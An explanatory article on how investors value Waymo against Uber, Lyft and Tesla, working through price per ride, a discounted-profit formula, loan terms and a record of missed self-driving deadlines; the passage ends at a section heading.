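# Valuing Self-Driving Companies Against Ride-Hailing Firms, and Whether the First to Succeed Captures the Market

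## The companies, their businesses and their prices in 2026

Ride-hailing is the sale of car trips through a phone app. Uber, which started in San Francisco in 2009, and its smaller American rival Lyft built the business with human drivers who use their own cars. Newer companies sell the same trips in robotaxis, cars that drive themselves within a defined area. Waymo runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. It began as a project inside Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns most of it. Tesla, the electric-car maker, wants a large share of the market, as do several smaller developers in America, Britain and China.

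Companies count robotaxi trips in different ways. A driverless ride is a trip with no company employee in the car to supervise or take over. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, opened in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and by April 2026 only a handful of its cars ran without them, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*. Waymo's published counts cover rides in cars with nobody at the wheel.

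In 2026 investors valued Waymo at roughly the same price as Uber, although Uber's app handles about 45 million trips and deliveries a day and so matches Waymo's total for 2025 in about eight hours. A share is a claim on future profit, and investors reduce that profit by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, to estimate its value today. A small company can therefore cost as much as a large one if investors expect it to grow enough.

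Some of those buyers expect a winner-take-most market, in which rivals survive but one company takes most of the sales and profit. They expect this because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, and density effects, in which more cars and riders in one area shorten pickups and reduce empty driving. Sceptics respond that riders and suppliers often multi-home, meaning they use several competing apps at once, so customers can easily leave a leader that raises its prices.

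### One fare through two businesses

Uber is a ride-hailing platform that matches riders with drivers through an app and keeps part of each fare. Its gross bookings are the total that customers pay through the platform before drivers, restaurants and others get their money. In the third quarter of 2026, gross bookings were $59.8 billion and revenue was $14.8 billion, according to a summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Uber therefore booked about 25 cents of each customer dollar as revenue. At that rate, if a passenger pays $20 for a trip, the full $20 counts toward gross bookings, just under $5 is revenue, and most of the other $15 goes to the driver.

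Uber pays for insurance, card fees, customer support, advertising and engineers out of its $5. Its operating profit for the quarter was $1.4 billion, a little over two cents per dollar of bookings, or about 47 cents on the $20 trip. These are averages across rides and meal deliveries, and a trip in a given city can look quite different.

Uber's drivers buy and fuel their own cars and bear the cost of waiting between passengers, so Uber can enter a new suburb without buying vehicles. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in equipment, reflects this. It was 17.2% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Uber (NYSE:UBER) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026). That is about $2.5 billion.

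Waymo is an integrated operator: it develops the driving system, runs the fleet and sells the rides. If a rider pays the same $20 through Waymo's own app, all of it is revenue, and no driver takes $15. But Waymo has to pay for the car and its sensors, charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots and the remote staff who help stuck vehicles. It also has to recover the cost of many years of engineering. Waymo bears the cost of idle cars too, so much depends on utilisation, the share of a car's available time, or of its miles, spent carrying paying riders.

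Alphabet publishes no separate accounts for Waymo, so how the $20 divides among those costs is not public. It reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which also includes an internet-access business and other units. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had $372 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, as Hong reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). That is a loss of about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Some of the loss comes from the other units, and much of Waymo's share presumably comes from research and opening new cities, so the figure does not show the loss on a typical ride.

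Growth costs an integrated operator far more than it costs a platform. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Part of the money comes from a $5 billion loan, the company's first. The interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). That margin alone costs Waymo about $260 million a year, more than a sixth of Other Bets' current annualized revenue.

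The two kinds of company overlap more than the $20 example suggests. Waymo sets the fare and sells the ride in most of its cities, but it buys its cars from manufacturers and leaves most cleaning and maintenance to contractors. Axios called it a technology supplier and "not an operator" for those last two reasons. That is a fair description of the upkeep, but setting fares and selling rides seem to matter more for who ends up with the profit. In Austin and Atlanta, however, passengers reached Waymo's cars through Uber's app, Fortune (2026) noted, and Lyft began matching riders with Waymo cars in Nashville in September 2026. Contracts between the companies divide those fares. Uber expects to have about 700 fully driverless cars from its partners on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027.

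### What the companies cost

Uber's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so it has a market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. On the morning of 4 November 2026, the shares stood at $71.04 and the company was worth about $145 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.1% to $71.04 on Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026). Eight days earlier, it was worth $134.4 billion at its lowest close in a year.

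Waymo has no daily share price, so its valuations come from funding rounds, in which investors buy new shares directly from the company. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a post-money valuation of $126 billion, according to its announcement, *Accelerating our global growth*. That figure includes the new cash, so investors valued the company at $110 billion before the round. In the previous round, in October 2024, investors had valued it at more than $45 billion, according to The Star's *Waymo seeks to raise US$16bil in financing round* (2026).

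At the start of December 2026, Waymo was in early talks about a sale of employees' shares that would raise about $500 million and value the company at about $140 billion, according to *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). The investment firms Blackstone and Sequoia were discussing leading the deal together. The terms could still change.

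Lyft is far smaller than either. FinancialContent's *Lyft (NASDAQ:LYFT) misses Q3 2026 revenue estimates, stock drops* (2026) put its market capitalisation at $7.09 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026) reported gross bookings of $5.6 billion for the quarter, with more than a billion rides expected over the full year. Tesla was worth far more, at $1.53 trillion in December 2025. *Waymo in talks to raise billions at over $100 billion valuation* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) attributed much of that value to investors' hopes for self-driving and humanoid robots. The total also includes a global car business, so it doesn't show how much investors think Tesla's robotaxis are worth.

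| Company | Value and date | Rides | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Profit or loss, third quarter of 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $126 billion, February 2026; talks at about $140 billion, December 2026 | 15 million in 2025; 500,000 a week in April 2026 | Under $372 million (the figure for all of Other Bets) | Operating loss of $2.05 billion for all of Other Bets | Waymo; 东方财富网; Axios; Hong |
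| Uber | About $145 billion, 4 November 2026 | 4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, deliveries included | $14.8 billion | Operating profit of $1.4 billion; net profit of $512 million | 24/7 Wall St.; secwatch.observer |
| Lyft | $7.09 billion, early November 2026 | Over 1 billion expected in 2026 | $1.82 billion | Net loss of $9.7 million | FinancialContent; 24/7 Wall St. |
| Tesla | $1.53 trillion, December 2025 | A handful of driverless cars in April 2026 | Mostly from car sales, so not comparable | Mostly from car sales, so not comparable | Babu and Lamba; Axios |

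Both platforms had a better quarter than their net results suggest. Uber's net profit of $512 million includes a $476 million pre-tax loss from the falling value of its stakes in other companies. Lyft would have made a profit without $117.9 million of charges for legal, tax and regulatory matters, but its managers warned that more could follow, so the charges are hard to treat as a one-off.

Among the smaller developers, Wayve, a British maker of driving software, opened an $85 million sale of employees' shares in July 2026 at a valuation of $8.5 billion (Prior, *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation*, 2026). Uber is one of its backers. Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis mainly in Chinese cities and have listed their shares in New York and Hong Kong. Aurora, listed in the United States, puts its driving system into long-haul trucks, so its share price depends more on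 freight than on taxi fares.

### Why $126 billion and $145 billion are different kinds of number

Both figures are the price someone paid for a few shares multiplied by the total number of shares. The two figures differ in who the buyers are, what they buy, and how often they buy.

Any investor can buy Uber's shares on any trading day, and those who think the price is too high can sell or short them. In a private funding round, such investors can only stay out. Waymo's February round also covered only just under 13% of the company ($16 billion out of $126 billion), and the employee sale under discussion would cover less than 0.5%.

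Investors in private rounds also tend to get preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Suppose a start-up sells a tenth of itself for $100 million, giving it a headline valuation of $1 billion, and a buyer later acquires the whole company for $500 million. If the investor held ordinary shares, it would receive $50 million, but with preferred shares and the usual right to take its money out first, it receives the full $100 million. The original $100 million therefore bought some protection against loss as well as a tenth of the company. Multiplying that price by ten values every share as if it had the same protection, which makes the headline valuation too high. Waymo's announcement did not include the terms of its new shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much this affects its valuation, if at all. The protection usually lapses when a company lists on a stock exchange.

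Alphabet was to supply about $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Waymo confirmed that its parent took part but did not disclose the amount. Alphabet would lose much less than an outsider by overpaying for new shares, because the money would go to a company it already mostly owned. The outsiders' investment is therefore better evidence of Waymo's value, and on Bloomberg's figure it came to about $3 billion, or 2.4% of the $126 billion valuation. That is still a lot of money to risk, and the outside firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round. It seems reasonable to treat $126 billion as a price that some well-informed optimists accepted. We don't know whether the wider market would pay that for the whole company.

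Uber's valuation is also more current than Waymo's. By late October 2026, Uber had lost roughly a third of its value in a year. Waymo's official valuation had stayed at $126 billion since February, despite good and bad news, because there had been no new funding round.

### The price of a ride

With those cautions, the two companies' prices can be compared per annual ride. Waymo's price of $126 billion, divided by its 15 million rides in 2025, is $8,400 per ride. Uber had 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, or 16.4 billion a year at that pace, so its price of $145 billion is about $8.80 per trip. Investors therefore pay about 950 times as much for each annual Waymo ride as for each annual Uber trip.

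Uber's trip count and valuation both include deliveries. In *Uber Earnings*, a note for the research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) considered delivery growth the brighter part of Uber's third quarter and still had concerns about rides. Including deliveries distorts the comparison very little. If only half of Uber's trips carried passengers, and those rides accounted for the entire $145 billion, the value per ride would rise to about $18. Lyft offers a cleaner check because it has no meal-delivery business like Uber's. Its $7.09 billion valuation, spread over a billion rides, is about $7 per ride.

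A larger correction is needed because the companies book different shares of the $20 fare. Waymo books all of it on rides it sells itself, while Uber books about a quarter, so a Waymo ride should be worth more to the company if the car costs less than a driver. Even after a fourfold adjustment for this, Waymo would still be more than 200 times as expensive per ride.

Growth matters most. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, so a count from that year is out of date, while Uber's trips rose 16% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At the 500,000 paid trips a week that Axios reported in April, Waymo would give 26 million rides a year, and the $140 billion price now under discussion would be about $5,400 per annual ride. The price in the October 2024 round was more than $9,000 per annual ride, since Waymo must have given fewer than 5 million rides in 2024. Waymo's price per ride has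 fallen since then, even though its total price has roughly tripled.

Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Half a million weekly trips over 4,000 cars is about 125 trips per car per week, a rough figure because the trip count dates from April and the car count from October. If Waymo meets its target and finds enough riders to keep up that rate, it would provide 130 million rides a year. A price of $140 billion would then be about $1,100 per annual ride, still more than 120 times what investors pay per annual ride for Uber.

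## How expected future profit becomes a price today

Whether Waymo's high valuation per ride is sensible depends on how much profit its future rides will bring, how soon, and how likely those rides are to happen.

If an investor can earn 12% a year on other investments of similar risk, $100 today becomes $112 in a year, so a promise of $112 next year is worth $100 now. Over ten years at 12%, $100 grows to about $311, so a dollar due in ten years is worth about 32 cents today. In general, an investor divides a sum due in T years by (1 + r)^T to find its value today, where r is the discount rate (12% in this example).

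Bank analysts usually forecast a company's profit for every year, discount each figure and add up the results, a method called discounted cash flow. Morgan Stanley used it for Waymo with forecasts covering a couple of decades, according to Sherwood News' *Alphabet's self-driving car company loses 40% of its value* (2019). A quicker version needs a profit forecast for only one year, far enough ahead for the business to have matured.

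### The formula step by step

Start with M, the total that passengers will pay for rides in year T. Multiply it by s, Waymo's share of the market, to get Waymo's own fares, and by m, the profit margin, to get what is left after all costs and taxes. Then multiply by k, the number of dollars an investor would pay in year T for one dollar of yearly profit. The result is Waymo's value in year T if the plan works. Finally, multiply by p, the chance that it does work, and divide by (1 + r)^T to bring the value back to today:

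V = p × s × M × m × k / (1 + r)^T

Failure counts as zero here, which is a little harsh, since a failed company may still have patents and cars to sell.

A reasonable middle figure for the multiple k is 20, since Uber's price of $145 billion is about 26 times its yearly operating profit at the third-quarter pace and about 14 times its free cash flow. The multiple also reflects expected growth after year T. If a company pays out all its profit, and that profit grows by g a year forever, k equals 1 / (r − g). A multiple of 20 therefore requires the discount rate r to be five percentage points above the growth rate, which could be 8% and 3% for a company that has proved itself by then.

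### What $140 billion requires

The formula can also be used to find the profit that would justify a given price. This example uses the $140 billion valuation at which Waymo was discussing a share sale in December 2026, and assumes a 12% discount rate, a ten-year wait, a multiple of 20, a 50% chance of success and a 20% profit margin. These assumptions are illustrative, since the buyers have not published theirs.

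If investors require a return of 12% a year, Waymo's $140 billion valuation must grow to an expected $435 billion by 2036. If Waymo has a 50% chance of success and would be worth nothing if it failed, it must be worth twice that, $870 billion, if it succeeds. At a valuation of 20 times profit, it would need to earn about $43 billion a year. With a 20% profit margin, that would require about $217 billion a year in fares.

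Uber's gross bookings, including deliveries, run at about $239 billion a year. Waymo would have to sell nearly that much and earn almost eight times Uber's current operating profit. The $217 billion is in 2036 dollars, so the target is somewhat easier than it sounds. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, it is about $170 billion in today's money.

An investor who accepts these inputs expects to end up with either 6.2 times the purchase price or nothing. Assuming certain success and using a discount rate of 20% gives the same $140 billion. Two investors who quote very different rates may therefore not disagree much, because one may have included the chance of failure in the rate and the other in p. Including it in both would make the value too low.

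How hard it would be to reach $217 billion depends on the size of the market, and estimates of that vary widely. Americans spend around $50 billion a year on ride-hailing, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*. The article also reports a forecast by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that self-driving technology could be worth $1 trillion or more in America alone. Sri's *Tesla Vs Alphabet’s Waymo* reports that the fund manager ARK Invest projects a global robotaxi market of $10 trillion.

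| Size of the market | Yearly sales | Share Waymo needs for $217 billion |
|---|---|---|
| American ride-hailing today | $50 billion | More than four times the whole market |
| Uber's worldwide bookings today | $239 billion | 91% |
| Khosrowshahi's figure for America | $1 trillion or more | 22% or less |
| ARK's figure for the world | $10 trillion | About 2% |

If the market stayed at $50 billion, a complete monopoly would justify a price of only $32 billion. In a $10 trillion market, Waymo could be far behind several rivals and still be worth $140 billion. So the price alone does not show that investors expect one winner, since they may simply expect a huge market. Most of the growth would have to come from people who now drive themselves, because ARK estimates that ride-hailing makes up just 3% of daily vehicle miles in Austin. Khosrowshahi's trillion also fits less closely than the table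 suggests, because it covers the technology in general and may include software for private cars and trucks.

### How far the answer moves

The chance of success and the margin are both guesses, and modest changes to them have a large effect on the yearly fares that Waymo would need in 2036 to justify a $140 billion valuation. The table shows the fares needed as these two guesses vary, with the other inputs unchanged.

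| Chance of success | 10% margin | 20% margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $870 billion | $435 billion | $290 billion |
| 50% | $435 billion | $217 billion | $145 billion |
| 75% | $290 billion | $145 billion | $97 billion |

The supported price is also proportional to market share. Suppose passengers spend $435 billion on robotaxi rides in 2036. If Waymo captures half of that spending, or $217 billion, it supports the $140 billion price. A quarter would support $70 billion, and 80% would support $224 billion.

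Because the inputs are multiplied together, small shortfalls compound. If the chance of success, the market share and the margin each turn out a fifth lower, the value falls by almost half, to $72 billion. If each is a fifth higher, it rises to $242 billion. Share and margin are also likely to move together, because a Waymo with strong rivals would have a smaller share and would probably have to cut its fares, reducing its margin. Halving both lowers the price to $35 billion. This is why it matters so much to investors whether a single company wins, even if the market turns out to be large.

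Delay greatly reduces what a company is worth today, even if nothing else goes wrong. At a 12% discount rate, each extra year of waiting takes about 11% off the value. Three years take off about 29%, or 34% at a 15% rate. If Waymo reached the same riders, fares and profit in 2039 instead of 2036, a value of $140 billion would fall to just under $100 billion at the 12% rate, and an investor who had paid $140 billion would have overpaid by about $40 billion.

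A delay would also mean more years of losses. At its present pace, Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, would lose about $25 billion over three more years before discounting, though Waymo accounts for only part of that.

### What the formula leaves out

This calculation leaves out everything before year T, which for Waymo is mostly spending. At its present pace, a Waymo car gives about 6,500 rides a year, which would bring in $130,000 at $20 a ride. Collecting $217 billion a year in fares would therefore take nearly 1.7 million cars, more than 80 times the fleet planned for the end of 2027. Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts the price of the newer purpose-built cars at under $50,000 each. At $50,000, the fleet would cost about $84 billion. A 20% margin can allow for wear on those cars, but somebody has to buy them before they earn anything. Later in the decade, some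 of the money could come from Waymo's own profits, and other companies might own part of the fleet.

If Waymo sells new shares to raise the money, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution. New investors who pay a fair price receive shares worth what they put in, so today's shares are worth V minus the present value of the money Waymo has yet to raise. If that present value is $30 billion, V has to be $170 billion for today's shares to be worth $140 billion. The profit required in 2036 then rises from $43 billion to $53 billion, and the fares required rise to $264 billion, which is more than Uber's present bookings.

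The freedom to stop investing can raise a company's value. A project might need $10 billion now and $30 billion in three years, with a 30% chance of being worth $100 billion. Leaving discounting aside, a company that commits the full $40 billion at the start expects to lose $10 billion. But if the first $10 billion of spending shows whether the project will work, the company can keep the other $30 billion if it won't, and so expects to gain $11 billion. Waymo's owners can make this kind of choice before each new city or order of cars. They can also expand into businesses that the formula ignores, such as trucks or licences for carmakers. Such options are worth most when the outcome is very uncertain, so a buyer could reasonably pay more for Waymo than the formula gives. The extra amount is hard to estimate, and people can easily use such options to defend almost any price.

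### Waymo's value from 2018 to 2026

Analysts were making assumptions like these well before Waymo had much of a business. According to 9to5Google's *Morgan Stanley says Alphabet’s Waymo unit could be worth as much as*, Morgan Stanley suggested in 2017 that Waymo could be worth $70 billion, assuming that 3 million Waymo cars would cover 1% of the world's road miles at $1.25 a mile.

The forecasts of 2018 were more optimistic. Benzinga reported that Justin Post of Bank of America expected yearly revenue of $1 billion by 2020 and $50 billion by 2029, from up to 600,000 cars and with margins of around 25%. At 20 times profit and a 12% discount rate, Post's 2029 figures would have justified a value of about $72 billion in 2018 if success were certain, and about $36 billion if the chance of success were 50%.

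Anthony DiClemente's team at Evercore, an investment bank, accounted for the chance that Waymo would fall short when valuing the company. In the team's $100 billion scenario, Waymo would charge 25% less than Uber and reach $10 billion of revenue by about 2025. After weighing other possible growth rates and market shares, the team valued Waymo at $65 billion, according to *This Valuation Says Google’s Waymo Unit Is Worth More Than Tesla* (2018). By Asplund's estimate, Waymo's revenue was running at about $284 million a year at the end of 2025, less than 3% of the scenario's $10 billion.

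Eric Sheridan of UBS expected Waymo to have $114 billion of revenue by 2030 from maps, an operating system for self-driving cars, robotaxis and sales to passengers during the ride, Business Insider reported. He valued the company at between $25 billion and $135 billion, with $75 billion as the central case, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Could Hit $114 Billion In Revenue By 2030*. Such a wide range was probably appropriate, given how little anyone could know at the time.

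The most famous estimate of that year came from Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley, who gave Waymo a potential value of $175 billion. He included only $45 billion of this in the bank's target price for Alphabet's shares, as *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018) reported. That is about a quarter of the potential value, as if the bank had put the chance of full success at one in four. Later articles tended to cite only the $175 billion, which makes the subsequent fall in Waymo's valuation look steeper.

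In September 2019 Nowak cut the estimate by 40%, to $105 billion. The bank had underestimated how long Waymo would keep safety drivers in its cars and how slowly the service would spread, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). It also expected lower profit on rides and slower progress in deliveries. At a 12% discount rate, a delay of about four and a half years would alone reduce the estimate by 40%. Since Nowak also lowered the profit forecast, the delay in the bank's model was presumably shorter.

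Waymo's first outside funding round, in March 2020, valued it at $30 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020). The round eventually raised $3.2 billion (Waymo, 2020). The valuation was less than a third of the $105 billion an analyst had estimated within the previous six months. Investors had an interest in a low price, but they were risking their own money and the analyst was not, so the $30 billion is better evidence of what Waymo was worth then.

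In its next round, in June 2021, Waymo raised $2.5 billion, again at a valuation of about $30 billion according to the data tracker DefiLlama (2026), though Verdict noted that the company declined to discuss its valuation. Waymo next raised money in October 2024, when it took in $5.6 billion at a valuation of more than $45 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Waymo Valued Above $45 Billion After Funding* (2024).

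In April 2025, Truist analyst Youssef Squali argued that Waymo could eventually be worth more than $160 billion and that Alphabet's share price included nothing for it (Khan, 2025, *Waymo's potential*). Less than a year later, a funding round valued Waymo at $126 billion.

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Waymo's value rose from about $45 billion to $110 billion before the new cash. At a 12% discount rate, being fifteen months closer to the expected profits adds about 15% to the value. If investors also doubled their estimate of the chance of success, say from one in four to one in two, the formula gives about $104 billion, which accounts for most of the rise. They may instead have raised their forecasts of the market or the margin, and we can't tell which from the price alone. If the estimated chance is now one in two, doubling it again would make success certain, so another rise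 on that scale would have to come mainly from a bigger market, a bigger share or higher margins.

Early investors' stakes grew less in value than Waymo itself because the company issued new shares. Waymo's valuation rose 4.2-fold between mid-2021 and February 2026. Someone who held 1% of the company at the start and bought no more shares would have owned about 0.76% after two further funding rounds. The stake's value would have grown about 3.2-fold, a return of nearly 30% a year. Alphabet limited its own dilution by buying many of the new shares, and the investment firm Deepwater estimated that Alphabet still owned about 70% of Waymo after the 2024 round.

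### Two views of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi business is harder to value because it has no price of its own, so analysts have to separate it from the car business. In the best-known attempt, *ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2029*, ARK Invest's Keeney, Korus and Maguire (2024) predicted a share price of $2,600 in 2029. They ran their model many times, drawing each of 45 inputs from a range of values. A quarter of the runs ended below about $2,000 and a quarter above about $3,100.

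Fortune (2024) reported that robotaxis supplied nearly 90% of Tesla's value and earnings in the model, which implied a rise of roughly 1,350% in the share price. Electric cars made up about a quarter of forecast sales but only around 10% of earnings, according to Tesla North's *ARK’s 2029 Expected Value for Tesla* (2024). The $2,600 is a price in 2029, so it needs to be discounted. At 12% a year over five years, it is worth about $1,475 in 2024, still about eight times Tesla's share price at the time.

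Transparency Lab's unsigned critique, *the $2,617 question* (2026), lists some of the numbers in ARK's model. ARK projected $766 billion of robotaxi revenue in 2029 and valued Tesla as a whole at $8.27 trillion. The robotaxi share, nine-tenths of that value, is about $7.4 trillion, or nearly $10 for each dollar of robotaxi revenue. In the Waymo example, a 20% margin and a multiple of 20 give $4 of value per dollar of revenue. ARK's ratio is easier to defend if Tesla's customers own many of the cars, because Tesla would then count only its cut of the fares as revenue and could keep more of that revenue as profit.

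A bigger weakness is how ARK treats the chance of success. By Transparency Lab's account, Tesla succeeds in both of ARK's cases, launching robotaxis in 2025 in the optimistic one and in mid-2026 in the pessimistic one. If ARK had given robotaxis even odds and valued a failed robotaxi business at zero, its target would have been roughly $1,430. ARK's funds also own Tesla shares, so ARK gains if other investors believe the forecast.

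*ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2027*, which describes ARK Invest's previous model, set a target of $2,000. The newer target of $2,600 in 2029 is equivalent to a rise of 14% a year between the two dates, so ARK could push the date back two years without lowering its valuation much. Cathie Wood, ARK's chief executive, kept to the $2,600 figure in a 2026 interview with Switzer. She promised a new model that would let readers slow the robotaxi rollout and see how the price changed.

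Ryan Brinkman of JPMorgan disagreed with ARK mostly about timing. In a 2024 research note reported by Quartz, he expected Tesla to show a robotaxi concept but to earn no "material revenue" from it "likely for years to come". After talking to Tesla's investor relations chief, the bank expected a self-driving car by 2027. A service starting then would have about two years to reach ARK's $766 billion. Reaching that figure at Waymo's present fares per car would take almost 6 million robotaxis. Tesla has talked of building 2 million to 4 million Cybercabs a year, so production may not be the main obstacle. But only a handful of its cars were running without monitors in April 2026, so Brinkman's timing has held up better so far.

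Analysts' estimates for Tesla have also changed by large amounts before. In 2015, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley estimated that a Tesla ride service could be worth as much as $244 a share, more than half of the stock's target price at the time. By September 2018 the estimate had fallen to $95 a share, or $17.7 billion in total, about a tenth of the potential value the bank gave Waymo, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla's RoboTaxi Worth a Fraction of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Says*.

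### What lenders charged Waymo

Lenders care about different parts of the formula. They get back only their money and interest even if Waymo takes over the world's taxi business, but they may lose much of the loan if it fails. The terms of Waymo's $5 billion loan are therefore evidence about how lenders see the bad outcomes.

Waymo first sought to borrow $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus's *Driverless Taxi Service Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders*. Even that amount would have been among the largest loans ever made to a company that loses money before counting interest, taxes and wear on its equipment. One of Octus's sources said lenders were reassured by Waymo's intellectual property and the money shareholders had invested. Mehraj wrote for Reuters in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the debt would have no credit rating and could carry an interest rate more than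 five percentage points above the benchmark.

Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the final loan at the reported 5.25 points, and ten more lenders joined, according to Dina. Strong demand seems to have made the loan bigger but not cheap. Two of the lenders, T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, had also bought shares in February's round, so they had a second reason to want Waymo well funded.

The margin gives a rough estimate of default risk, because a lender breaks even when the margin equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the fraction of the loan it would lose in a default. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a margin of 5.25 points covers a default risk of nearly 9% a year. Their actual estimate of the risk is probably lower, because the margin also has to pay them for tying up their money and for taking on risk at all.

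A 50% chance of failure over ten years, as in the Waymo example, is about 6.7% a year. If lenders lost 60% of the loan in a failure, they would need a margin of about four points to cover that risk, which leaves a little over one point for everything else. The loan is therefore consistent with even odds, but also with other combinations of risk and loss. Waymo could also fail as a business without defaulting on the loan. Alphabet might repay the debt to protect its own reputation, and a buyer might pay something for the patents. The loan is only 4% of February's valuation, so Waymo might be able to cover it even after losing most of its value.

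If the benchmark stands near 4%, Waymo pays a little over 9% a year on the $5 billion it borrowed, or about $460 million. Shareholders in the example earn 20% a year if all goes well. They need the higher return because lenders have first claim on whatever remains if things go badly. Borrowing is still cheaper for Waymo's existing owners if they believe in the company. To raise the $5 billion from new shareholders at February's price, they would have given up about 3.8% of Waymo, a stake that would be worth $33 billion in 2036 in the example's good outcome.

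## The record of missed dates

Waymo's investors are relying on a kind of forecast that has often been wrong. Since 2012, companies have publicly forecast when driverless cars would arrive, and most of those dates passed without the promised cars.

### What the companies promised

Google co-founder Sergey Brin set the first well-known date in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars. Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In March 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told a TED audience that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

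Ford and Lyft both expected large-scale self-driving ride services by 2021. In August 2016 Ford announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing" for that year, in a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016). A month later Lyft's co-founder, Zimmer, wrote in *The Third Transportation Revolution* that self-driving fleets would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. He expected self-driving cars to handle every Lyft ride within ten years, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Lyft began matching riders with Waymo cars in Nashville in September 2026, the month the ten years ended.

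General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would open a driverless ride service in several big cities in 2019, two years before Ford planned to (Jenkins, 2017, *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*). It also expected to cut the cost of a ride from $2 or $3 a mile to well under $1 by 2025. Also in November 2017, Uber announced a plan to buy up to 24,000 Volvos between 2019 and 2021 and fit them with its own driving system.

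Waymo's largest promises date from 2018. In March, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, enough for "a potential one million trips per day". Two months later, Fox News (2018) reported that Waymo had agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and planned to open a service near Phoenix that year with nobody in the driver's seat. Both vehicle numbers were upper limits, so neither deal committed Waymo to a particular fleet size.

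Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the most promises. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In July 2025 he expected to reach probably half the American population by the end of that year if regulators approved, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025). Six months later he expected fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Tesla also planned to enter seven more cities in the first half of 2026, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings*.

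| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2024 | Public rides in Miami | 2026 | Met in January 2026 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Partly met: opened on time, but with monitors in the cars |
| Brin, September 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people | 2017 | Three years late: public driverless rides near Phoenix, October 2020 |
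| Waymo, May 2018 | Ride service near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | End of 2018 | Nearly two years late: opened with safety drivers, driverless for the public in October 2020 |
| GM, November 2017 | Driverless service in several big cities | 2019 | About three years late: San Francisco in June 2022, Phoenix and Austin that December |
| Musk, October 2016 | Coast-to-coast drive without human help | End of 2017 | Eight years late: a Tesla owner reported one at the end of 2025 |
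| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless car for ride services | 2021 | Never met |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides self-driving | 2021 | Never met |
| Uber, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos | 2021 | Never met |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars and a million trips a day | 2022 | Never met: about 4,500 cars of all makes in November 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Never met: 500 in January 2026, most with a person supervising |
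| Musk, July 2025 | Service for half the American population | End of 2025 | Never met |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Seven more cities | Mid-2026 | Missed: only a handful by late July |
| Waymo, December 2025 | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half that in November |
| Musk, January 2026 | A quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | A handful of cities in Texas and Florida in July |

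Of the thirteen promises that have come due, one was met in full and on time. Most of those met late were for a first service in some city, which usually started two or three years behind schedule. Nearly all the unmet promises were about scale, such as a million cars or most of Lyft's rides. Forecasters were therefore much better at predicting when a driverless car would work somewhere than how fast fleets would grow, and Waymo's valuation depends mainly on fleet growth.

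The Jaguar plan also assumed that 20,000 cars would make a million trips a day, which is 50 trips per car, while Waymo's cars now make about 18 a day.

### How Uber, Ford and GM gave up

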